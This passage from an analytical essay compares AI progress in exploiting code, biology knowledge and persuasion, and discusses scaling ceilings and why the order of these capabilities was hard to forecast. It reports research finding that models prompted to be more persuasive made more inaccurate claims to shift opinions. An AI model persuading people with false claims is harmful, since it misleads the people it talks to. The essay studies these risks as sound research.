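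Prompts also mattered. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The claims did not have to be true, and the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

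#### Personalisation

Tailoring arguments to the listener had a small effect. The researchers told some models what a participant already thought and why, and sometimes also gave details such as age and political party. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Many people had expected tailoring to be AI's main advantage in persuasion.

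#### Why the ceiling depends on listeners

Listeners limit how persuasive a model can become, whereas a program responds to an exploit in the same way however many attempts came before and sets no limit on an attacker's skill. Someone who already rates their agreement with a statement at 95 out of 100 can move up by only 5 points. Someone who disagrees has more room to move, but may have commitments that no argument will shift. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of the methods they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. They also cite theories of communication in which persuasion has hard psychological limits.

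Attention is another limit on persuasion, and perhaps a lower one. The researchers paid the participants, who could have stopped after two exchanges but typically stayed for seven. Outside an experiment, few people may want to spend nine minutes discussing tax policy with a model that fills its replies with facts. A better model can't make anyone start the conversation, even if it can make the conversation more interesting. Some of the effect also fades, with 36% to 42% of it remaining in a follow-up a month later.

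The scaling exponent for persuasion can't be determined without knowing the ceiling on opinion change, just as the exponent for text can't be determined without knowing the irreducible loss. Suppose a model moves opinions by 10 points, ten times as much compute adds 1.59 points, and the distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power of compute. If the ceiling is 16 points, the extra compute removes 27% of the distance, which implies an exponent of 0.13. If the ceiling is 30 points, it removes 8%, which implies an exponent of 0.04. Under the theoretical formula for compute, with a smoothness of 2, those exponents correspond to about 13 and 54 dimensions. The same measurement could therefore suggest that persuasion is a low-dimensional task or a very high-dimensional one, depending on the ceiling, which is a property of the audience.

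These experiments tested models that were current in May 2025, and several generations have followed. The results are better evidence of which methods increase persuasion than of how persuasive the latest models are.

### Whether the record gives an order

Each capability comes first by some reasonable threshold.

| Threshold | First to reach it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beating specialists on open-ended written questions | Biology | AI Security Institute tests, early 2024 |
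| A clear effect in a controlled trial of the activity itself | Persuasion | Hackenburg and colleagues, from December 2024 |
| Success in nearly every attempt at a whole task | Code exploitation | Zero Energy results, December 2026 |

Supporters of any ranking could choose the row that matches it. The thresholds also mean different things for different subjects. Persuasion has no natural starting point, since a leaflet can change some people's minds and quite weak models could too. It has no natural point of success either, because even a very persuasive model changes most opinions little, if at all. Whether an exploit works is closer to a yes-or-no question, although the two versions of ExploitBench show how much the answer depends on the targets.

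A common scale might help, and the most useful one for safety would be how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The biology trials measure this directly. In the cyber ranges, the models attack alone, and nobody measures how a novice would do with and without their help. Hackenburg and colleagues compared talking to a model with having no conversation, rather than with talking to a human persuader. The existing results therefore cannot be converted into one ranking, although new trials with matching control groups could begin to provide one.

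A single ranking also assumes that the capabilities advance separately. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how agents built on language models can increasingly run specialised biological design software without a person handling each step. Models that get better at programming therefore also get better at some biological tasks. Similarly, if models persuade people mainly by supplying facts, they become more persuasive as they gain knowledge.

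### Which explanation fits each trend

Automatic checking and investment fit the evidence on code exploitation best. The AI Security Institute's tasks require a model to exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, and a program can usually confirm success. Progress became faster starting with reasoning models, whose training relies heavily on such checks. Intrinsic dimension fits badly because it is a fixed property of the data, so it cannot explain why the rate of progress changed. The institute's estimate of the doubling time fell by almost half, and models then improved faster than even the new estimate implied. A general speed-up across all subjects could explain the change, but the mixed biology scores of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that recent gains have not been general.

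The amount of data explains the early lead in biology knowledge reasonably well. Biologists have published a vast literature, and Smith and colleagues found that models do better on topics with more publications when asked for scholarly references. Much practical skill is never written down, which would help explain the gap between results on written tests and results in the laboratory. However, the wrong advice in the 2025 trial shows that missing practical skill is only part of the reason.

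Biology also helps to separate the effect of automatic checking from that of investment. The two usually go together because developers spend heavily where a computer can mark the answers. A program can mark a virology question with a fixed set of correct options as easily as it can mark an exploit. If automatic checking were enough, virology scores should have risen quickly too, but GPT-6.2 Astra gained only three points. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train models to write and repair software, and little reason to train them to answer questions about pathogens. This is only weak evidence for investment as the explanation, because the virology test may be close to its practical ceiling.

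None of the four explanations accounts for persuasion on its own. There is plenty of persuasive text, yet extra scale brought only small gains. Post-training had a larger effect, which suggests that developers' choices are part of the explanation, but OpenAI may not have been trying to make either version of GPT-4o persuasive. Persuasion can't be checked automatically, which probably slows deliberate training. The conversations used to train the reward model lasted about nine minutes each and took more than 8,000 hours of people's time in total, whereas a developer can run thousands of attempted exploits at once. A reward model is a partial substitute for an automatic check, because it predicts what people would think and a model can practise on those predictions. It had only a small effect on the leading models, which suggests that it is not yet a very good substitute.

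These explanations come after the fact, and each could be wrong. Nobody assigned investment or checkable answers to the three subjects at random, so we can't separate the causes. Intrinsic dimension has not been properly tested here, because that would require comparable measurements from all three.

### Why a match found afterwards is not a forecast

Pedashenko and colleagues found the lowest dimensions in biomedical papers and some of the highest in opinion writing. This fits the dimension theory if the threshold is beating specialists on written questions, because biology was the first of the three capabilities in which models did so. But models passed that threshold at the beginning of 2024 and the measurements date from 2025, so they could not have been used to forecast it. If the threshold is instead set by controlled trials of the activity itself, persuasion comes before biology and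 the same measurements give the wrong order.

A random ranking of three capabilities is right one time in six, so a researcher who can choose among three thresholds, several estimators and several collections of text after seeing the results will almost certainly find a combination that gives the right ranking. The explanations based on checking and investment have the same problem. They fit the record better than dimension does, but partly because people already knew the record when they formed them.

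Even those closest to the models have found these results difficult to predict. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from tests over the previous few days. After the Zero Energy results, Henry de Zoete, who runs the AI Security Institute, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports.

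The biology trial did come with forecasts made before the forecasters knew the results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what the trial would find. A ranking by dimension would also have to predict the outcome of a specified trial before the result was known.
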